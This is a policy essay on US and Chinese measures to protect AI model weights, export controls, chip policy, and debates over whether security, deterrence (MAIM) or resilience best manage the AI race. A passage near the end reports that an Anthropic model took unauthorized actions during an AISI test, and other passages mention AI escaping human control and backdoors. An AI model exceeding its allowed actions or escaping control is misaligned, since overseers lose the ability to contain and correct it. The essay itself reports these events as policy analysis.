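China's longest-standing worry is losing access to foreign technology. Stanford HAI recounts that the American chip controls of October 2022 shocked Chinese developers, a month before ChatGPT was released. China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists foreign export restrictions among the risks of AI because they could interrupt supplies of chips, software and tools. American officials would probably class such interruptions as a trade problem rather than a risk of AI.

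The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei apply the same reasoning to models, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). They argue that a bank that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the model, and may lose access at any moment. A Chinese closed model solves the first two problems, but its owner could still cut the bank off. The bank avoids all three only if it holds the weights itself. Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026, after an American order, is an example of the loss of access they fear.

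The Chinese government also worries that foreign models express foreign views. Rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and under a 2024 standard, companies that build on another developer's model should choose one registered with the authorities. In practice, this keeps American models out of Chinese consumer products.

Data can also leak from Chinese AI companies to American ones. In September 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited by InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code starting July 10.

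China regularly accuses the United States of hacking. In December 2024, its national cyber emergency center said an American intelligence agency had broken into two Chinese technology companies to steal trade secrets. Outsiders can't easily check such claims, but they are plausible, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had hacked Huawei's network. In 2026, two people told Reuters that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

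As Chinese models improved, officials also began to worry about losing them. In April 2026, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion deal to buy Manus, an AI startup founded in China. The authorities investigated whether Manus and other startups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

### How Chinese scholars read American measures

*From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, analyzes the American measures of June 2026. It concludes that Washington still wants light rules for industry, and so is not simply moving from deregulation to regulation, but that it also wants to see frontier models earlier and have more control over how people use them.

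The researchers see the voluntary review in EO 14409 and the partnerships in NSPM-11 as parts of one system, in which the government tests a model first, "trusted partners" get it next, and everyone else gets it later. They expect access to the best models to depend less on money and more on whether Washington trusts the buyer, which could divide the world into blocs and leave out poorer countries. They also worry that armies using AI will process information faster without judging it better, and could mistake a local clash for the start of a larger conflict.

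This is a fair reading of the June documents, and it draws heavily on American analysts. It probably overstates how much the partnerships limit companies, which can decline to join. The description of tiered access also fits proposals that Chinese scholars made a month earlier, which the analysis does not mention.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip

On July 31, 2025, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

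The CAC published no technical evidence. It relied on what some American politicians wanted, which is weak evidence of what Nvidia had already built. But Nvidia's denial is hard to verify, because no customer can check every circuit in a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Two weeks later Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The trackers were in the packaging and the servers, so they are not evidence about the H20 itself, but they make the suspicion look less far-fetched.

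China had commercial and political motives too. Washington had blocked H20 sales in April and agreed to allow them again only in mid-July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting. A security warning also helps Huawei sell its chips. The security fears and the commercial interest can both be real, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

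The suspicion will be easier to defend if Congress passes the chip-tracking requirements in its December 2026 defense bill, because future Nvidia chips might then contain a mechanism that the American government required.

### Chinese chips as a security measure

The CAC had used similar grounds before. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory chip maker, and gave few details of the alleged risk. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

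A stricter, unpublished rule followed. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centers with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on the others case by case. Privately funded data centers could apparently still buy foreign chips.

The government supports domestic suppliers with money as well as orders. In May 2024 it set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Some local governments also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips, according to the Financial Times.

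These subsidies are needed because the chips are less efficient. The Financial Times reported that they used 30 to 50% more electricity than the H20 to produce the same amount of text. An operator that uses 50% more electricity at half the price pays 25% less than it would to run the H20 at full price, and the local government covers the discount.

The larger cost is computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, as Cheung and Wang report. At that rate, a data center built around 10,000 Nvidia chips would need 40,000 from Huawei, and Huawei can't make enough. Liang also said that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. (Tests of finished models put the gap at months, so Chinese developers evidently make up for much of the shortage in other ways.)

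Software is another obstacle to using Chinese chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips after encouragement from the authorities, and that the attempt failed. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The report relied on unnamed sources, but if it is accurate, a security policy delayed a leading developer.

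Guaranteed customers should help Chinese chipmakers improve, and Liang believes that domestic products are "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's software advantage. Published weights also help, because any chipmaker can adapt its hardware to a model without asking the developer. China accepts worse chips now and in return gets suppliers that Washington cannot order to install a shutoff. Those chips may still have ordinary flaws, which foreign hackers will look for.

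### What the law requires of AI companies

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the law now mentions AI for the first time. The changes, which took effect on January 1, 2026, commit the state to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing infrastructure, write ethical standards, and strengthen risk monitoring. The AI provisions are mostly a statement of policy and give developers no specific duty to protect model weights. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures, such as a very large data leak, to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which is a small sum for a company as large as Alibaba.

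An older part of the law probably matters more. Organizations must sort their computer systems into five levels according to how much harm a breach would do to the public or the state. They must register systems at level two or above with the police, and have those at level three or above inspected every year. RAND's five security levels instead measure how capable an attacker the defenses could stop. A Chinese AI company could therefore satisfy the police at China's level three without being able to stop a foreign intelligence service.

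China also requires companies to report problems quickly. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious cyber incident, and most other operators have had four. Under a 2021 rule, companies that make software and network equipment must tell the industry ministry about a new flaw within 48 hours of learning of it. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry passes these reports to bodies including the intelligence service. The rule may therefore help Chinese hackers as much as it helps defenders.

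The AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, not law. Its first version warns that attackers could steal a model's parameters or structure, or alter a model and plant a backdoor. A second version, published in September 2025, puts more emphasis on open-source models and on AI escaping human control. Neither version is a detailed engineering standard like the one Thiergart and colleagues drafted for American developers.

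### Limits on travel

China is trying to stop AI experts from taking their knowledge out of the country. According to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Staff at state-owned companies and sensitive research institutes had long faced such limits.

New rules on leaving and entering China took effect on September 15. They allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving for breaking export control or technology trade rules in ways that could endanger China's industrial or technological security. People who engage in illegal activities abroad could face a travel ban of six months to three years after they return, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist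 in Singapore, said the terms were vague and outsiders would learn how China uses them only from actual cases.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that some AI and chip executives' husbands, wives and children also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. A second Newtalk report notes that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether it covered every restricted employee's family. The published rules concern people who have broken the law or are under investigation, while the reported approval requirement applies to people because of the jobs they hold, and no public document lists who they are.

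Travel limits could make it harder for American companies to hire Chinese researchers, but they could also backfire. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. Graduates who expect to lose the right to travel later have a reason to leave while they still can.

### What became of the July proposals

Reuters reported on July 7, 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had spent a month discussing new controls with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Three sources described talks about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including some not yet released. The limits might cover both closed and open-weight models, but perhaps only future ones. One source said officials had also discussed making it an offense under national security law to leak or steal AI technology, and restricting who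 could invest in AI startups.

The theft proposal had not reached legislation by mid-August, according to Cheung and Wang, and no public measure since then has created such an offense. A new offense might change little in practice, because China's criminal code has made it a crime since 2021 to steal trade secrets for a foreign organization, with more than five years in prison for serious cases. A 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law also widened the range of documents and data it protects. By creating a new offense, the state would mainly signal that it regards a private company's model as its own concern.

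The discussions about overseas access led the Commerce Ministry to propose on October 16 that 23 AI technologies be added to China's export control catalog (商务部 2026), a milder step than a cutoff. CSET explains that the catalog bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a longer list.

The draft would ban exports of technology for AI that writes and mutates malicious software. It would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve national defense, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. It could be hard to tell what this restriction covers, because a good general coding model can find flaws too, and companies have to judge for themselves whether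 the current registration rule applies to them.

The ministry said in a question-and-answer statement carried by 凤凰网 that the controls would not cover foreign customers' access to Chinese models through an API, website or app, even if a model contains restricted technology. But installing such a model on servers abroad would count as an export. Public comments closed on November 15, but one requirement took effect immediately. Companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or come under foreign control. The last condition would apply to a foreign takeover like Meta's purchase of Manus.

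DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration by October 22, according to an account linked to state television cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). Foreigners were already using both companies' models, so registration changed little. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the aim as overseeing how the technology spreads abroad.

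So far, the United States has gone further than China in cutting off foreigners, because its June order also affected customers who only used Anthropic's models online.

### Open abroad, secret at home

China publishes model weights openly but restricts where the people who made them can go on vacation. Its October draft is meant to reconcile openness with control. The draft excludes technology that is already public. Developers who want to publish new restricted technology would need a license, but Xinhua, the state news agency, quotes the ministry as saying that in most such cases it would grant approval as soon as the company files.

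As a result, a developer might need an ordinary license to install a restricted model on one foreign bank's servers, but could get almost automatic permission to give the same model to every bank in the world. The rule makes more sense as a way to let the ministry restrict releases later. The ministry would hear about each release beforehand and would not need a new law to stop granting licenses automatically.

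Some Chinese scholars want firmer limits on what developers can release. At a meeting organized by China's highest court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would file paperwork for basic models, undergo a security assessment for frontier models, and generally not publish technology that bears on national security. Huang Li would forbid releasing any model whose weights could help someone make biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Under that rule, China would probably have had to block the release of GLM-5.3.

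An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little, since most people lack the computing power to run the biggest models at a dangerous scale, and the United States already has stronger ones. This argument is only partly convincing, because a criminal group could easily pay to rent enough chips to hold a model as large as Kimi K3. That model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to AKE's *China* (2026). At one byte each, they would fit on about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would cost $60 an hour if each chip rents for $3 an hour.

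*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives other reasons why Beijing has allowed these releases. Chinese networks were already vulnerable to American spies, so a better hacking model mostly changes an existing problem. American models are also about six months ahead, so the first disaster will probably involve one of them, and Beijing may expect to have time to react. Relying on that lead is risky because China is trying to close it. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control, and the October draft fits that view.

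### State orders and voluntary partnerships

| Task | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting break-ins | One hour for critical infrastructure, four for most others | No general federal duty for AI developers; 15 days in California, and 72 hours in New York from 2027 |
| Reporting software flaws | Makers must tell the industry ministry within 48 hours | Companies choose whether to join Gold Eagle |
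| Keeping out the rival's technology | Reported ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centers | Pentagon ban on DeepSeek and other covered AI |
| Staff | Reported travel approval for leading specialists | Agencies may help willing companies vet staff |
| Foreign access to the best models | Registration of transfers; online access stays open | Export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, later lifted |
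| Protecting weights | General network security duties | Voluntary partnerships |

A clear advantage of state direction is that a careless company cannot opt out. China can also act in weeks, as it did with registration. But when officials make a mistake, it affects every company. If they push developers toward Chinese chips too early, for example, the whole industry loses time.

The contrast is also less sharp than the table suggests. American officials used export controls and pointed requests to hold back models in June, and Chinese officials consulted companies for months before publishing the October draft.

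### What outsiders cannot see

Legal duties to protect networks do not always prevent basic security mistakes. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, even though China's rules on network protection had been in force for years. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it quickly after Wiz got in touch.

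That is one incident at one young company, and there is little other evidence. No leading Chinese developer has published an independent rating of how well it protects its unreleased models. Outsiders don't know how many employees can copy the weights, how much the security services help, or how many specialists need permission to travel. American companies disclose too little as well, but reporters, courts and congressional committees sometimes force out more.

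Chinese developers publish many of their best models online, but ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back some versions of Qwen. Every developer also has training methods and unfinished models that it would rather keep private.

### A concern both countries share

Both countries' documents treat the theft of model weights as a problem. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. President Biden's executive order and a set of company commitments on the American side covered the protection of weights. Among the Chinese documents, an industry report mentioned model theft as early as 2021, Tencent described ways to protect weights, and a standards body told AI services to keep the systems that train models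 separate from those that answer users.

Siddiqui and colleagues rate the overall overlap on cybersecurity as moderate, and find clearer agreement on weight theft than on the general security of AI systems. Their evidence is dated, because they collected the documents in April 2024 and President Trump has since revoked the Biden order. The Chinese evidence came mostly from companies and a standards committee, so it is a better guide to what engineers thought than to what the leadership would agree to.

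The United States and China both fear theft of their AI, but each mainly fears the other, so they are not partners in preventing it. Their interests overlap more when the thief is a criminal or terrorist group. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety during the Cold War. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The channel could help if a gang stole a model capable of attacking both countries' banks, but the government that lost the model would first have to admit the loss to its main rival.

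## Does tighter security help a country win or slow it down?

Tighter security helps the leading country if it makes theft much less likely and delays progress by only a few weeks. If it delays progress by several months, the country may lose more of its lead than it would have lost to theft. Nobody has good figures for how much tighter security would reduce theft or slow progress. Some strategists also think that rivals would be more likely to fight over AI if they could no longer reach each other's systems.

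### A calculation with invented numbers

People who favor strict security usually see it as a way to keep an existing lead. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies are well ahead in computing power and mainly need to avoid helping China catch up. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind.

An example with invented numbers shows when the argument holds. Suppose a country leads its rival by eight months, and the theft of its best model would cut the lead to two. If the chance of theft is 50%, the expected lead (the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances) is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2, or 5 months. If better security lowers the chance to 10%, the expected lead rises to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2, or 7.4 months.

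The security work may also delay the leader by d months. The lead is then 8 − d months without a theft and still two months after one, because the thief copies whatever the leader has built by then. The expected lead is therefore 0.9 × (8 − d) + 0.1 × 2 months. When d is about 2.7, this falls back to 5 months, the expected lead without the security work. If the delay is shorter than that, the security work leaves the country better off.

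The answer depends heavily on how far behind the rival would be if it stole nothing.

| Lead if nothing is stolen | Expected lead, 50% chance of theft | Expected lead, 10% chance of theft | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 5.0 months | 7.4 months | 2.7 months |
| 7 months | 4.5 months | 6.5 months | 2.2 months |
| 4 months | 3.0 months | 3.8 months | 0.9 months |
| 3 months | 2.5 months | 2.9 months | 0.4 months |

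If a rival is three months behind, stealing gains it only one month, so preventing the theft justifies less than two weeks of delay. The middle rows match AISI's estimate that the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail by four to seven months. But Chinese developers already distill American models, and some thefts may have gone unnoticed. Without any copying, the gap might be wider, which would strengthen the case for security.

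### What the numbers leave out

The illustration includes only one theft, but each new model gives thieves another chance. If the chance of theft is 50% per model, the chance of losing at least one of the next five is about 97%. At 10% per model, it is still 41%. Delays can also repeat. A secure building delays research once, but rules that slow all research by 5% take away about 18 days every year.

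It also treats the country as one developer. Spies can target the least careful company, so one developer's precautions may not make the country's lead any safer. But a delay at one company would set the country back only slightly if another American company was close behind.

China's chip shortage would limit what it could do with a stolen model, so a theft might do less damage than the illustration assumes. A country that uses AI widely may also gain more from a three-month lead than another country gains from an eight-month lead. An article in Lawfare objects to calling AI competition a race, because the competition has no finish line. If so, an extra month of lead has no fixed value, and a government should consider how it would use that month.

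If tighter security slows a country down, the country could use the extra time to make its models safer. A day spent fixing a dangerous model may be worth more than a day's lead, so counting every day of delay as a loss may overstate the harm.

### Protect the weights before the next models arrive

Arnold, a political scientist, argues for acting immediately because secure data centers and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. A government that waits until a model is clearly worth a major spying operation will have started too late. Arnold has also written about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, so the recommendation does not reflect a general preference for secrecy.

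The proposal would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Developers of medium-risk models would have to test them, disclose more, and keep the weights and new algorithms secret. For the most dangerous models, the government would audit the data centers, require security clearances, and classify both the models and the methods used to build them. The government would also share the cost, which might make companies more willing to cooperate.

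This position is strongest if future models are worth much more than today's. A theft in 2028 might then do far more harm than one now, and the calculation's two-month figure would not be very reassuring. But sorting models into tiers would be difficult, because Arnold would use traits such as the capacity for strategic planning, which nobody can yet measure reliably.

The specialists interviewed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important item on their list, above any technical protection. Such a strategy would require the government, because companies can make theft harder but cannot threaten a state with consequences.

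### Accept that a superpower will get in

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that keeping out a superpower is implausible and that security should focus on terrorists and rogue insiders.

One argument for focusing security on terrorist groups rather than China is that protection against a superpower would take years to build and might still fail. China also has models only months behind the leading American ones, so a stolen model would add less to its abilities than to those of a terrorist group that had nothing comparable. A government also has cities and an economy to lose if it misuses a weapon, which gives it a reason for restraint that a terrorist group may lack.

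Two developments have weakened the argument since 2025. AI now lets less skilled attackers attempt attacks that once required a state's hackers, so defenses designed for criminals have to be stronger. China would also have to guard any model it stole, because a terrorist group that could not break into an American company might find the copy in a Chinese agency easier to reach.

### Put adoption and patching before secrecy

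Other writers would put less effort into guarding the lead and more into preparing the country to cope without one. If rivals usually catch up within months, a protected model loses most of its value by the following year, but a hospital that has fixed the security flaws in its network benefits no matter which country is ahead. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that AI may be finding such flaws faster than organizations can repair them.

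Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND apply the idea to military strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think it is dangerous to believe that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will win an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that belief drives an all-out race. They propose a resilient AI ecosystem that could withstand a rival's advance, which would give a country less reason to panic when its rival announces a breakthrough. Their proposal draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

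The weakness of this position is that it assumes there will be time to recover. It looks sensible if AI keeps spreading from leaders to followers as it has since 2023. But if one country's AI suddenly began improving itself much faster than anyone else's, patching hospital software would not close the gap. Patching would still be useful, and it conflicts with the other positions only over money and skilled staff.

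### Vulnerability as a restraint

*Superintelligence Strategy* is better known for a more unsettling proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Its name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the argument, which goes like this:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that could defeat even a nuclear-armed rival.
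2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the AI peacefully, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. The likeliest way to get there is to let AI do all the research on the next AI, without people. This could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. The developer might also lose control of the result, which would alarm even its allies.
4. Rivals are able to interfere. The largest data centers are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, the supply chain for chips is fragile, and most companies' security is poor. A state could start by quietly spoiling a training run and, if that failed, damage the site.
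5. Governments on both sides know all this, so they hold back from the most provocative projects and have a reason to negotiate limits and inspections.

Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to make this less chaotic by explaining in advance which activities would provoke them and by starting with mild measures. They also advise against hardening AI sites so heavily that a rival would see it as a step toward war.

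Researchers disagree about whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a country would lose about as much by stopping its project as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well continue and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if the country continues, because the country has to spend heavily on protection and may choose a less alarming way of doing research. This reply is reasonable but concedes a lot, since a country that continues more slowly has not been deterred.

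Wildeford and Delaney give the fullest list of other objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. AI advances in small steps, so it is unclear which step should provoke an attack, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. A project might be hidden or spread over many sites. Sabotage might fail, or the victim might rebuild. Sabotage could also start a war, since a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American superiority to the risk of nuclear war, and if Washington expects that choice, the threat of sabotage would do little to deter it.

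Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can work. They point out that nobody has shut down the American power grid by cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly how it would respond. Deterrence may have prevented such an attack, but Volt Typhoon's hackers still spent years inside American utilities preparing for one.

The security researcher David Abecassis argues that fully automated AI research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to notice and act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Nobody has fully automated AI research, so neither estimate can be tested yet.

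Events since 2025 have slightly changed some of these arguments. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that governments considered missile strikes on data centers unacceptable, but in March 2026 Iranian drones hit three data centers. However, Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop a particular AI project. AI's growing role in AI research has also made the third step of the argument easier to believe.

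MAIM's most awkward problem is that it needs security of just the right strength. Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep models away from terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage. That is somewhere around SL3 on RAND's scale, and holding a whole industry at that level would be difficult. A skilled criminal could also exploit a weakness left open for a rival government. American voters might object to their government deliberately leaving a $2 billion data center exposed.

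Barnett and Scher see a high risk of war under a deterrence regime such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), though they expect it to slow AI development, which they want. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would keep changing each side's capabilities. It also finds that an unrestrained race raises the risk of escalation, so the dangers of MAIM alone are not a reason to prefer racing.

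Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, proposes a gentler alternative to MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He recommends restraint on both sides, assurances and resilience, without threats of preventive war. His approach depends on each government believing the other's assurances, while MAIM was designed to work without that trust.

### What security costs

There is no reliable public estimate of what it would cost to protect model weights against a leading state. Gekker and colleagues list cost among the barriers that delay the adoption of even existing protections, and they want public money for measures that companies cannot justify commercially. Some of the cost would not appear in a security budget. For example, if a protective device reduced performance by 10%, a company would need about 11% more chips to do the same work.

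Losing talent could hurt American AI companies more than the cost of equipment, because the clearances Arnold proposes would also apply to their many foreign engineers. Vetting Anthropic for top-secret work took 18 months, longer than any lag Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models from 2023 to 2025. An engineer who had to wait that long might well take a job elsewhere and bring along the methods the clearance was supposed to protect.

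The export order of June 2026 covered foreign nationals living in the United States as well as customers abroad, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If a similar permanent rule applied to employees, it could keep a developer's foreign engineers away from its best model. How many would leave is unknown. China's travel limits also risk driving people away, and each country could benefit from the people the other loses.

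Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety promises. Each evaluator is one more person a spy could recruit, but evaluators can read internal documents and question staff without being able to copy the weights. A company that restricts access to the weights therefore gives up little security by letting evaluators in. Classifying training methods, as Arnold proposes, would harm outside scrutiny more than restricting access to the weights, because independent researchers could not study the methods or publish work on them.

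Poor security also causes delays. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026). In one incident, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions during a test by AISI. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. These pauses followed failures to contain the companies' own models rather than thefts, but isolated networks and tighter permissions help protect against both.

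### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.) In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company wanted time to better protect its weights and to improve its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they do what their developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

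Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on making its models more capable (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). That may set it back more than the six-week delay.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that under the group's model of AI progress, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The estimate is low largely because research continues during the delay.

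The two views lead to opposite answers in the invented example. If the full six weeks, or about 1.4 months, came out of the lead, the delay would be worth accepting for a country seven months ahead but not for one four months ahead. A loss of two or three days would be worth accepting in every row of the table. The AI Futures Project's figure comes from a forecasting model with very uncertain inputs, and it measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, which is only a rough stand-in for a country's lead. Still, it suggests that delaying a training run can make time for security with little loss of lead.

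Keeping researchers from using a new model would slow a company down much more. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build better ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because the wait applies to each new model. Security rules could accidentally have the same effect if a company locked away every new model for two weeks while it approved researchers to use it.

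A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders cannot rule that out, or tell how much of the pause will go to security and how much to alignment. Six weeks is enough time to remove stray copies of the model weights and reduce the number of people with access to them, but not to build the isolated sites needed to protect them from a leading state.

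### Does better security ease the race?

Security could let a leader slow down without being overtaken. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A leader that expects its newest model to be stolen has little time for caution. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China could progress at half the American pace without American help. If the United States were six months ahead, it could stop for a year before China caught up. If a theft had cut the lead to two months, it could stop for only four months.

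Slowing American AI development would also slow China somewhat. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies had less capable models, Chinese developers would have less to distill or steal. This effect is greatest when American security is poor. Good security makes China's pace depend less on America's, but it gives the United States a longer lead that it could use to slow down.

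Companies may already think this way. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post guessed that American developers had become more willing to slow down because their new defenses against distillation had made them less afraid of China. The timing fits that guess but doesn't confirm it.

Even a well-protected lead may not leave enough time to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, while Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Security alone could therefore allow a slowdown of only months, and a longer one would probably need China's agreement. Amodei wants to seek that agreement where compliance can be checked, but rejects a pause. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show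 China that the United States is serious.

A country with a more secure lead might also be tempted to move faster. Protection from Chinese spies does not ease the competition between Anthropic and OpenAI, and either company might use the extra months to develop new capabilities. A rival that can no longer see the leader's progress may assume the worst. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily fortified race could invite "panic and uncontrolled escalation", and their argument here is stronger than their argument for leaving data centers easy to sabotage.

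Security intensifies the race mostly when it hides what a country is doing. A government could keep its model weights secret and still let its rival verify how much computing power was going into a training run. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centers. Congress is considering similar location checks in the Chip Security Act, but the bill covers only chips that leave the United States, so it would give China no information about American data centers.
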